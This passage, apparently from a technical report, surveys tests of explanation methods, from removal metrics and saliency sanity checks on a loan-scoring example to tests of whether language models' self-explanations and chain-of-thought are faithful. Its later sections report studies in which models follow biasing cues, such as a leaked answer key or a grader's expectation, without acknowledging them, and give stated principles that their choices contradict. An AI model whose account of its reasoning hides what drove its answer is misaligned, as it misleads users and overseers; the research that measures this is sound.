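| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, replaced | The score falls more where the attributions are larger | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The rationale removed | The score falls | One comparison, or an average over rationale sizes |
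| Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale removed | The score stays high | One comparison, or an average over rationale sizes |
| Deletion | Top-ranked features removed in steps | The score falls early | Area under the curve |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored in steps | The score rises early | Area under the curve |

Changing just one of the choices can hide an error. When one feature is removed at a time, the Shapley values for the loan applicant have an infidelity of 66.7 but a faithfulness correlation of 0.996, because a correlation ignores the overall size of the numbers.

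Shanklin and colleagues built a small model to prove that metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. The model has four yes/no features, here called A to D. The input has all four features and scores 20. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. With only two features present, the score is 1 for A and B, 7 for B and C, 6 for C and D, and 5 for A and D. They compared three explanations, measuring infidelity by removing one feature at a time and using each explanation's top two features as its rationale.

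| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The attributions 12, 3, 2, 1 predict every single removal exactly, but the pair A and B scores only 1 without the other two features, so these attributions score worst of the three explanations on both other metrics. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially odd. Every number in the table is exact, so measurement error can't explain why the metrics disagree.

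Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the metrics test different claims. Readers cannot tell from a list of words whether the prediction depended on those words or whether they were enough to produce it, or from a list of numbers which changes the numbers are meant to predict. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want the intended use to determine the metric.

Sarpong and Commey instead recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. They cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another. This advice is sensible for a researcher who is testing a general-purpose method and can't know how people will use it. A team with a definite use in mind should choose the metric that matches that use in advance and treat the others as supporting information. If the team runs six metrics and then picks one, it can probably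 find support for whichever explanation it already preferred.

### The reasons in a loan-refusal letter

Shanklin and colleagues tried their approach on the letters that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require these letters to state the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation does not prescribe a method for selecting the reasons, and the lender need not explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. In 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew two circulars about refusals by complex algorithms, but the requirement to state reasons remains.

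The Wells Fargo procedure, by Nair and colleagues, ranks the possible reasons by their Shapley values relative to the approved reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the reasons that score highest on one form of faithfulness correlation. They also ask whether the law and the purpose of the letters justify the choices built into that metric.

They find good support for one choice, a reference profile close to the standard for approval. The letter has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and should show where she fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a more favourable one, the 75th percentile of each feature.

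A single reference profile near the threshold can still produce an incomplete letter. The approved applicant closest to the loan model's threshold of 60 scores 50 and has a low income, missed payments and an unflagged postcode. The applicant who scores 90 differs from her only in postcode, so the letter would omit missed payments, even though the higher-scoring applicant would also have been approved without them. Averaging over the three kinds of approved applicant who score 40 or 50 attributes 26.7 points to the postcode, 16.7 to missed payments and 3.3 to low income. A letter with two reasons would then include both factors that decided the case.

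How to treat interactions remains unresolved. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the model's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 of the 4 points to each interacting factor, so a letter that gives two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. Correcting the credit-use entry alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that entry were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

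Ranking factors by single removal would fix this case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Single removal then gives neither factor any credit, and the letter could omit the penalty. Shapley values would divide the penalty between the two factors.

Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases. They also leave for later work which response should count in a letter's favour and how to combine the comparisons. In the meantime, a lender could compute both rankings for every refused applicant and have a person review the cases where the rankings lead to different reasons.

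## Testing explanation methods on known answers and for stability

Removal metrics judge one explanation at a time, and they often disagree. Before relying on an explanation method, a team can also test the method itself on cases where they already know roughly what a correct explanation should look like. A convincing picture is not enough to show that the method works. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the heatmaps of some widely used explanation methods look strikingly similar to the output of an *edge detector*, a simple program that outlines the objects in a photograph without running any model.

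### Scrambling the weights or the labels

An explanation of a model has to depend on the model, so Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests that destroy what a network has learned and check whether its explanations change.

In the *model parameter randomisation test*, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, the tester generates a new heatmap for the same image and compares it with the original. In the *data randomisation test*, the tester shuffles the training labels, so a handwritten 0 may be labelled 7, and trains a new network on them. This network can memorise the shuffled labels but can only guess on new images. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

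If someone scrambles the loan model's weights and gets 10 + 60L + 5M + 5Z, the applicant who scored 90 now scores 80, mostly because of low income. A tool that still reports missed payments as the main reason isn't describing the scrambled model.

The researchers ran their tests on a network that classifies photographs and on smaller ones that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. *Guided Backpropagation*, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers scrambled.

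The results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were mixed. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value or its distance from the reference, so the picture remains visible in the explanation even when the gradient is random.

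### Criticism of the randomisation tests

An earlier paper from the same group, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), drew a reply from two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018). In their note, they argued that the heatmaps seemed similar because the analysis ignored signs and, for Integrated Gradients, counted pixels whose attribution is zero because they equal the reference. Similarly, in the loan model, an applicant with adequate income has L = 0, the same as the all-zero reference, so income gets no points whatever the weights are. Explanations will agree on that zero even when the weights differ, so the agreement is not evidence that the method ignores the model.

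Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the test's result depends on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. A random network may respond to it too, so the two heatmaps can look alike even if the method works perfectly. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on different parts of the image than a random one. One task joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to tell the existing methods apart.

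*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that noisy heatmaps do well on this test. A method scores better when its two heatmaps have less in common, and two heatmaps of random noise have almost nothing in common. A program that returned random numbers would therefore score extremely well. This may partly explain the success of the plain gradient, which is noisy in deep networks.

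They also showed that scrambling can change a network less than one might expect. If the intact lower layers don't respond to part of an image, that part stays irrelevant even when the layers above are scrambled. Some networks have *skip connections*, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When the researchers scrambled one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

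Binder and colleagues compared these results with a removal test on 1,000 photographs, replacing the patches that each method ranked highest with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, although they had done worse on the scrambling test. Several of the researchers helped invent layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had an interest in this result, but their argument about noise does not depend on it.

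The critics accept that an explanation should respond to the model's weights. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether an explanation responds at all, not to rank the methods that pass. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a failure applies only to the particular combination of method, network and task tested, and doesn't prove that the method ignores weights in general. A team should therefore run the test on its own type of model and data.

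### Repairs and cheaper versions

Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) takes up again. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The other no longer compares the two heatmaps for similarity but measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes after the tester scrambles the whole network:

relative rise = (complexity after − complexity before) ÷ complexity before

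*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies this version to satellite images and measures complexity by the entropy of the heatmap's values. Entropy is low if most pixels have nearly the same value and high if the values are spread out. A program that returned random numbers would no longer score well, because its output would be equally complex both times and the relative rise would be about zero.

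The same paper uses another test that takes less computation. It leaves the network unchanged and compares explanations of the same input for different classes. A heatmap for "forest" should differ from a heatmap for "harbour". *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) uses both kinds of test on networks for climate data.

Methods that work only by running the model, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, are almost certain to pass the scrambling test. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the output of a fully scrambled network no longer depended on which image patches were present, so both methods returned a blank map. The test is most useful for methods that use the network's internals, because they can produce a detailed map even when the network computes nothing useful.

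### Data and models with known answers

An explanation method can respond to the model and still identify the wrong features. Researchers test for this by creating data in which they know which features matter. Katakam, whose timings of attribution methods appeared earlier, generated tables with 20 columns. Five or six columns determined the right class, and the rest were random noise. He trained a network on each table and measured what share of the attribution went to the noise columns.

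| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit to every column | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |

LIME was almost as good as SHAP on the linear rule, but on the rule with interactions it was only a little better than giving every column equal credit. Katakam's method had the lowest share on all three tables, from 6.6 to 40.2 per cent.

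However, the known answer here is the rule that generated the data, and the networks may have learned something else. On the two harder tables, they classified every training row correctly, although Katakam had added random noise before assigning the classes. They must have memorised some of that noise, and may have used the irrelevant columns to do so. If so, part of the importance that SHAP assigned to those columns was correct.

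A team can avoid this problem by writing the test model by hand. Before using a SHAP program on its real model, the lender could run it on the three-feature loan formula and explain the applicant who scores 90. With the all-zero reference, the answer should be 10, 40 and 30. If the program returns 5, 22.5 and 17.5, it is comparing her with the average of all eight kinds of applicant. The check takes a few minutes and catches wrong settings, but it can't show how well the program will work on a model with hundreds of correlated columns.

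Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, ran a similar test on text in which nothing in the input predicted the label. They generated sequences of 20 symbols, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They then trained two language classifiers, BERT and ModernBERT, on 8,000 sequences each, with ten different random seeds. The classifiers could do no better than chance on new sequences. Over many sequences, the symbol with the highest attribution should therefore have been equally likely to come from any position.

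For ModernBERT classifiers trained on random labels, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but preferred full stops to commas. The classifiers may really have learned these preferences, so the methods aren't necessarily at fault. But both methods were explaining the same classifiers, so at least part of the difference between their results came from the methods. A team that sees an explanation method highlight the first word of every document should check whether it does the same for a model trained on random labels.

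### Planting a fault in the model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers and checked which ones the explanations revealed. In one experiment, they trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a picture of sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the network labelled 97 per cent of them as the animal they had been paired with, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

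The researchers compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the background, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Random heatmaps scored almost exactly 0. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal, but this standard was lenient because it was based on each method's own heatmap of the empty background.

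Explanations were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels and compared each mislabelled picture's heatmap with the one from a network trained on the correct label. The two heatmaps had a similarity of between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a reviewer could not have used them to pick out the mislabelled pictures.

Another experiment simulated a software error that resets part of a trained network to random weights. Resetting the upper layers did not change the explanations from Guided Backpropagation and related methods. Yet Guided Backpropagation had scored 0.58 on the background fault, about the same as LIME. A method that reveals one kind of fault can therefore miss another completely.

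The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were as follows.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
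| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps gave the model with the background shortcut the same median rating as the sound model. Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Ratings varied more widely for the model with the background shortcut, where participants most needed the heatmaps because a model with that fault can still make correct predictions.

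### Removing the strongest feature

A tester can also delete the feature that everyone expects to matter, retrain the model, and see whether the explanation changes. If the lender removes missed payments from its data and the explanation tool still lists them as a reason, the tool is describing lending in general rather than this model. The test resembles ROAR, which instead measures the retrained model's accuracy.

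*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to systems in which a language model explains a separate classifier for diabetes, reoffending or credit risk. To score an explanation, the researchers had a second language model use it to predict whether certain edits to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output, then ran the classifier to check. Guessing would score about 0.5.

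A language model with no tools for examining the classifier scored highest, at 0.74. It could presumably guess that glucose matters for diabetes. The researchers then removed one feature from each dataset (glucose, number of prior crimes or loan amount) and retrained the classifiers. The language model's average score fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text. The researchers' own system, which tests each claim by running the classifier before it answers, went from 0.70 to 0.71.

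The averages combine very different results. The language model's score fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on the reoffending data but rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on the diabetes data. Kim and colleagues treat the test as a diagnostic because each dataset had only 12 questions and retraining also changes a classifier in other ways. The test still shows that an explanation can score well on a familiar dataset without any information about the model.

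They also built a test in which general knowledge is less useful. They trained three agents to play the same computer game with different rewards. One was rewarded for finding diamonds, one was rewarded for hoarding items, and one lost points for attacking monsters. An explanation had to let the evaluator predict what a particular agent would do in an altered situation. The language model without tools scored 0.14, other systems scored at most 0.20, and the system that tested its claims scored 0.46. A version that only reflected on its draft and rewrote it scored 0.18, so the improvement came from running the agent.

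### From planted faults to unknown ones

Planted faults are easier to find than most real ones because they are usually strong and there is only one at a time. The researchers also know what the fault looks like, since they need an ideal heatmap for comparison, which nobody has in real use. In the hospital-tag and blurred-background experiments described earlier, attributions did much worse once the shortcut was diffuse or absent from the image.

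Success on a planted fault therefore shows only that the method can reveal this kind of fault, in this kind of model, to someone who examines the right inputs. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses an obvious background shortcut is unlikely to find a subtle one.

A team can make the test more realistic by planting the faults it most worries about in its own data, at several strengths. For example, the lender could alter the records so that one branch almost always predicts default, then weaken the pattern until the method no longer reveals it. One person should plant the fault and another should look for it. The set of models they check should include some unaltered ones, so the team can count false alarms.

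### Measuring stability

If two applicants are almost identical, people expect their explanations to be similar. The *local Lipschitz measure*, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola popularised in 2018, expresses this as the largest change in the explanation for a given change in the input:

L(x) = max over x′ near x of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ÷ ‖x′ − x‖

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars measure the size of a change. A small value means the explanation is stable near x.

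Suppose M can take values between 0 and 1, such as the share of recent payments that an applicant missed. For the applicant who scores 90, lowering M from 1 to 0.9 reduces the score to 85 and changes her Shapley values from 10, 40 and 30 to 10, 36 and 29. The sizes of these changes add up to 5, and dividing by the 0.1 change in M gives 50. The same calculation gives 10 for income and 40 for postcode, so L(x) is 50, the largest of the three results. L(x) depends on the units of each feature and on how the tester measures the size of changes, so testers can only use it to compare explanations under the same conditions.

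This measure isolates the effect of the input only if everything else stays fixed. Variation from two other sources can look the same to a user.

**Random sampling.** LIME and approximate SHAP vary between runs because they use random samples. For the applicant above, missed payments are equally likely to add 30 or 50 points in a random feature order, so an estimate from n orders has a standard error of 10/√n points. With three random orders, the postcode has a 12.5 per cent chance of wrongly ranking above missed payments. The chance falls to 5.5 per cent with ten orders and 0.6 per cent with twenty. Fixing the program's random seed makes the results repeatable, but only more samples reduce the sampling error.

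**Retraining.** As with the street-scene models, equally accurate models can have different explanations. Kamp and colleagues found that the favoured positions and symbols varied between training seeds more than chance would explain, for every combination of classifier, method and dataset. The explanation method may not be the cause of this variation, and more samples won't remove it. It matters to a lender that retrains its model every month, because an applicant could get different reasons in June and July even if her record and the decision stay the same.

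A team can separate the sources of variation in explanations by training several models, explaining each model's predictions on the same inputs several times, and comparing the variation within each model to the variation between models. It can then vary the inputs, using enough samples to make the random variation negligible.

### Why a stable explanation may be unfaithful

A tool that gave every applicant the attributions 10, 40 and 30 would be perfectly stable, with L(x) equal to 0 everywhere, but wrong for most of them. For example, an applicant with low income and a flagged postcode but no missed payments scores 40, and her correct attributions are 10, 0 and 20.

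With complete methods, the attributions sum to the difference between the model's score and a reference score, which limits how stable a correct explanation can be. If the score falls by 5 points, the attributions must change by at least 5 points in total, so the explanation must change abruptly wherever the score does.

The lender's decision is an extreme case. For an applicant with adequate income and a flagged postcode, the score reaches 60 when M is 0.6. Just below that value, the model approves the loan and the Shapley values for the decision are all 0. Just above it, the model declines the loan and M and Z each have a Shapley value of ½. The Lipschitz measure grows without limit near the threshold, although the explanations on both sides are correct.

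Comparing only inputs with similar scores doesn't solve the problem, because a model can reach the same score for different reasons. An applicant with only missed payments and one with low income and a flagged postcode both score 40, but their explanations should have nothing in common.

A better test changes how the data are written without changing what the model does. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, includes one such test, which shifts the inputs. For example, the lender could store "no" as 1 and "yes" as 2, and adjust the formula so that every applicant keeps the same score. Shapley values stay the same if the lender also recodes the reference. With gradient times input, however, the attribution for missed payments doubles from 50 to 100 for the applicant who scores 90. The applicant and the model's decisions haven't changed, so this instability is a fault of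 the method.

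## Testing the explanations that language models write

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application, approves or declines it, and writes a reason. This reason is a *self-explanation*, a model's written account of its own answer. A method such as SHAP computes its numbers by running the model many times. The model writes a self-explanation without any such measurement, one word at a time like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the words describe how it reached its decision.

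*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined an addition calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the digits and carried the one, the method taught in school.

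Many models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The model uses this text when it writes the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result, unlike an explanation written afterwards. However, the model may also use information that it never writes down.

Researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning is not a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7 per cent had central claims that depended on the account being true. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 out of 35. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so these figures are approximate.

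### Adding a biasing cue

One test adds something to the prompt that is likely to influence the model's answer, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt's examples so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. Their explanations gave detailed justifications for the wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

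Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a more recent version of the test, which has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer.
4. Count how many of these cases acknowledge the cue in the written reasoning.

The third step matters because a model that ignored the cue has nothing to acknowledge. A model may still switch answers by chance. Young asked each question without a cue only once, so a team with a larger budget should repeat the first step to see how often the answer changes without a cue.

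Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used the same design in 2025. In their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended on the cue, but had no clear relation to model size.

| Cue in favour of the wrong answer | Cases in which a model switched | Share acknowledging the cue |
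|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A hidden answer key lists it | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got it by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Young measured an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. He suggests that his cues were more explicit, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the cues and the scoring rule as well as the model, so comparing rates from different studies is risky.

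The scoring rule alone can change how models rank. Young's main judge was another language model, which had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. His second method counted certain phrases as acknowledgement and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of judges. The overall acknowledgement rate was 69.7 per cent with the first method and 82.6 per cent with the second. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, came seventh with the first method (68.3 per cent) and top with the second (98.9 per cent). A model can mention the professor's opinion and then argue for the same answer on other grounds, and whether that counts as an acknowledgement depends on the definition. A team should write its definition down first and check some of the verdicts by hand.

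The result also depends on which text the tester reads. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the gap varies with the cue. Models tended to disclose in their final answers that they had followed the professor, but not that they had followed the supposed earlier answer or the stolen answer key. If the lender's applicants see only the final text, the lender has to test that text, even if the reasoning discloses more.

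Some cues affect a model's answer but barely show in its written reasoning. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, asked two small models to judge ethical disputes and added a suggestion that the person telling the story was in the wrong. A DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 72.3 to 62.5 per cent, and a Gemma model's fell from 76.2 to 72.6 per cent. The researchers found explicit acknowledgements of the suggestion in 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses and in at least 4 of 500 Gemma responses. These shares are not comparable with Young's, because they include responses that the suggestion may not have affected. The researchers also examined the models' internals and found that much of the suggestion's influence passed through the question itself and through spaces and punctuation, where someone reading the reasoning would not notice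 it.

Zaman and Srivastava warn that the cue test can also overstate unfaithfulness, though Barez and colleagues, who cite the warning, consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. The test works only if models follow the cue, and some researchers expect it to stop working as models learn to resist such cues. However, the models Young tested still switched to the suggested answer in about a third of the runs with a written cue.

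### Shortening or corrupting the reasoning

If a model's written reasoning produces its answer, damaging the reasoning should often change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. In a separate test, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake, let the model continue from there, and asked for its answer.

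In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2 per cent. The researchers then changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent in the reasoning but not in the question. The model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead of 7.2, so it had evidently used the written steps.

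"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" plots how often a model gave its original answer against how much of its reasoning it was given, and measures the area above the curve. An area of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Questions | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 |
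| Logic puzzles (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.8 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 |

On the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time. On the easy science questions it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, probably because the model could answer them without any reasoning. How much the model relied on its reasoning was not closely related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. The logic puzzles ranked second for reliance, although reasoning hardly improved accuracy on them. A team should therefore run the test on its own task.

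Lanham and colleagues also tested two ways a model might benefit from its reasoning text without using the text's meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. These results concern a model from 2023 and may not hold for models since trained to reason at length.

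An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was false. A person who knows at once that 7 × 8 is 56 can still give a correct proof of it, and the same may be true of a model on easy questions. The researchers found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. They describe this as less faithful reasoning, but it may be partly because larger models need the reasoning less.

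Models can also correct mistakes without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning in which a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. If a model does this with a mistake that a tester has planted, it still reaches the right answer, but part of the work took place outside the written steps. The tester should therefore read the steps that follow the planted mistake to check whether the model corrects it openly, which would show that it took the mistake into account.

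### Changing the factor said to be decisive

Most self-explanations name a reason, and a tester can change that factor in the input and run the model again. Suppose the lender's language model makes the same decisions as the loan formula. For the applicant who scores 90, it writes that it declined her because of missed payments. When the tester removes the missed payments, the model approves her, so the explanation passes. But the model also approves her when the tester changes only her postcode, which the explanation did not mention. The tester therefore also has to edit factors that the explanation leaves out.

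Like single-removal scores, this test can miss a factor when another is enough to cause the refusal on its own, so the tester should try removing both. Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should run each version several times and compare how often the model refuses.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier tests of this kind because most changed only one factor at a time, so they could not show whether an explanation captures how factors combine. Artificial edits may also produce impossible cases. When the researchers applied an existing editing method to breast cancer patients' records, some of the edited records made no medical sense.

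### Predicting answers to similar inputs

Mayne and colleagues instead test whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. An observer who knows only that the lender's model declined the applicant with L = M = Z = 1 might expect it to decline a similar applicant with an unflagged postcode. An observer who was also given the explanation "missed payments together with a flagged postcode" would correctly predict approval.

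The procedure has four steps:

1. The model under test answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester selects a similar question.
3. A second language model, the *predictor*, sees the original question and answer and predicts how the first model will answer the similar question. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The tester runs the first model on the similar question and checks both predictions.

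The result is the *normalised simulatability gain*:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so they removed a net 30 per cent of its errors. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. The comparison without the explanation is essential because a predictor can often guess right from the original answer alone. But if it is already right 95 per cent of the time, the denominator is only 0.05, so a few lucky predictions can change the result a lot.

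The predictor must also predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a prompt with a warning that the model makes mistakes, even on simple questions, and an instruction to work from the model's apparent understanding of the topic.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions with a yes/no question, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The similar questions came from other real records that differed in at most two features, except for a set of moral dilemmas, which they prepared separately. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions, and they averaged the results over five predictors.

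Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent across models, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. By dataset, it was lowest on the moral dilemmas, at 6.0 per cent, and highest on diabetes records, at 42.8 per cent. The conclusions were the same when the predictors saw the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users.

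No model could have reached 100 per cent, because models sometimes answer the same question differently. The researchers estimated the highest possible gain for two of the models by repeating the questions many times. One scored 35.6 per cent against an estimated maximum of 77.8 per cent, and the other scored 34.9 per cent against 91.0 per cent. Random variation therefore explains less than half of each model's shortfall from 100 per cent.

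### Comparing a model's explanations with an outsider's

An explanation could help the predictor only because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. They used the three best models from each family.

| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
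|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, self-explanations were 1.7 to 4.3 points better than explanations from an outside model, even where the outside model was stronger. The researchers infer that models have some access to information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

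The advantage is small, though, because the outsider's explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain. Any capable model could therefore have provided most of the benefit after seeing the question and the answer. The explanations may still be accurate, because models trained on similar text may well use similar criteria. But a team that measures a gain of 30 per cent should not credit all of it to the model's knowledge of itself. It can run the same comparison to find out how much of the gain an outsider's explanations don't provide. General knowledge helped in the same way in the earlier test with the diabetes, reoffending and credit classifiers.

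### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors get the answer wrong after reading it. Across the models, this happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and wrote that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle, the vehicle should still have gone straight, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Both choices killed the four men, so a preference for saving the women would fit its answers better than the principle it gave. Claude Opus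 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

The researchers found little sign in general that models were concealing biases, although this looks like an instance of it. When predicting people's incomes, models were more likely to give highly misleading explanations if the similar case differed in education or occupation, but differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter for the task.

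### The optimistic and sceptical readings

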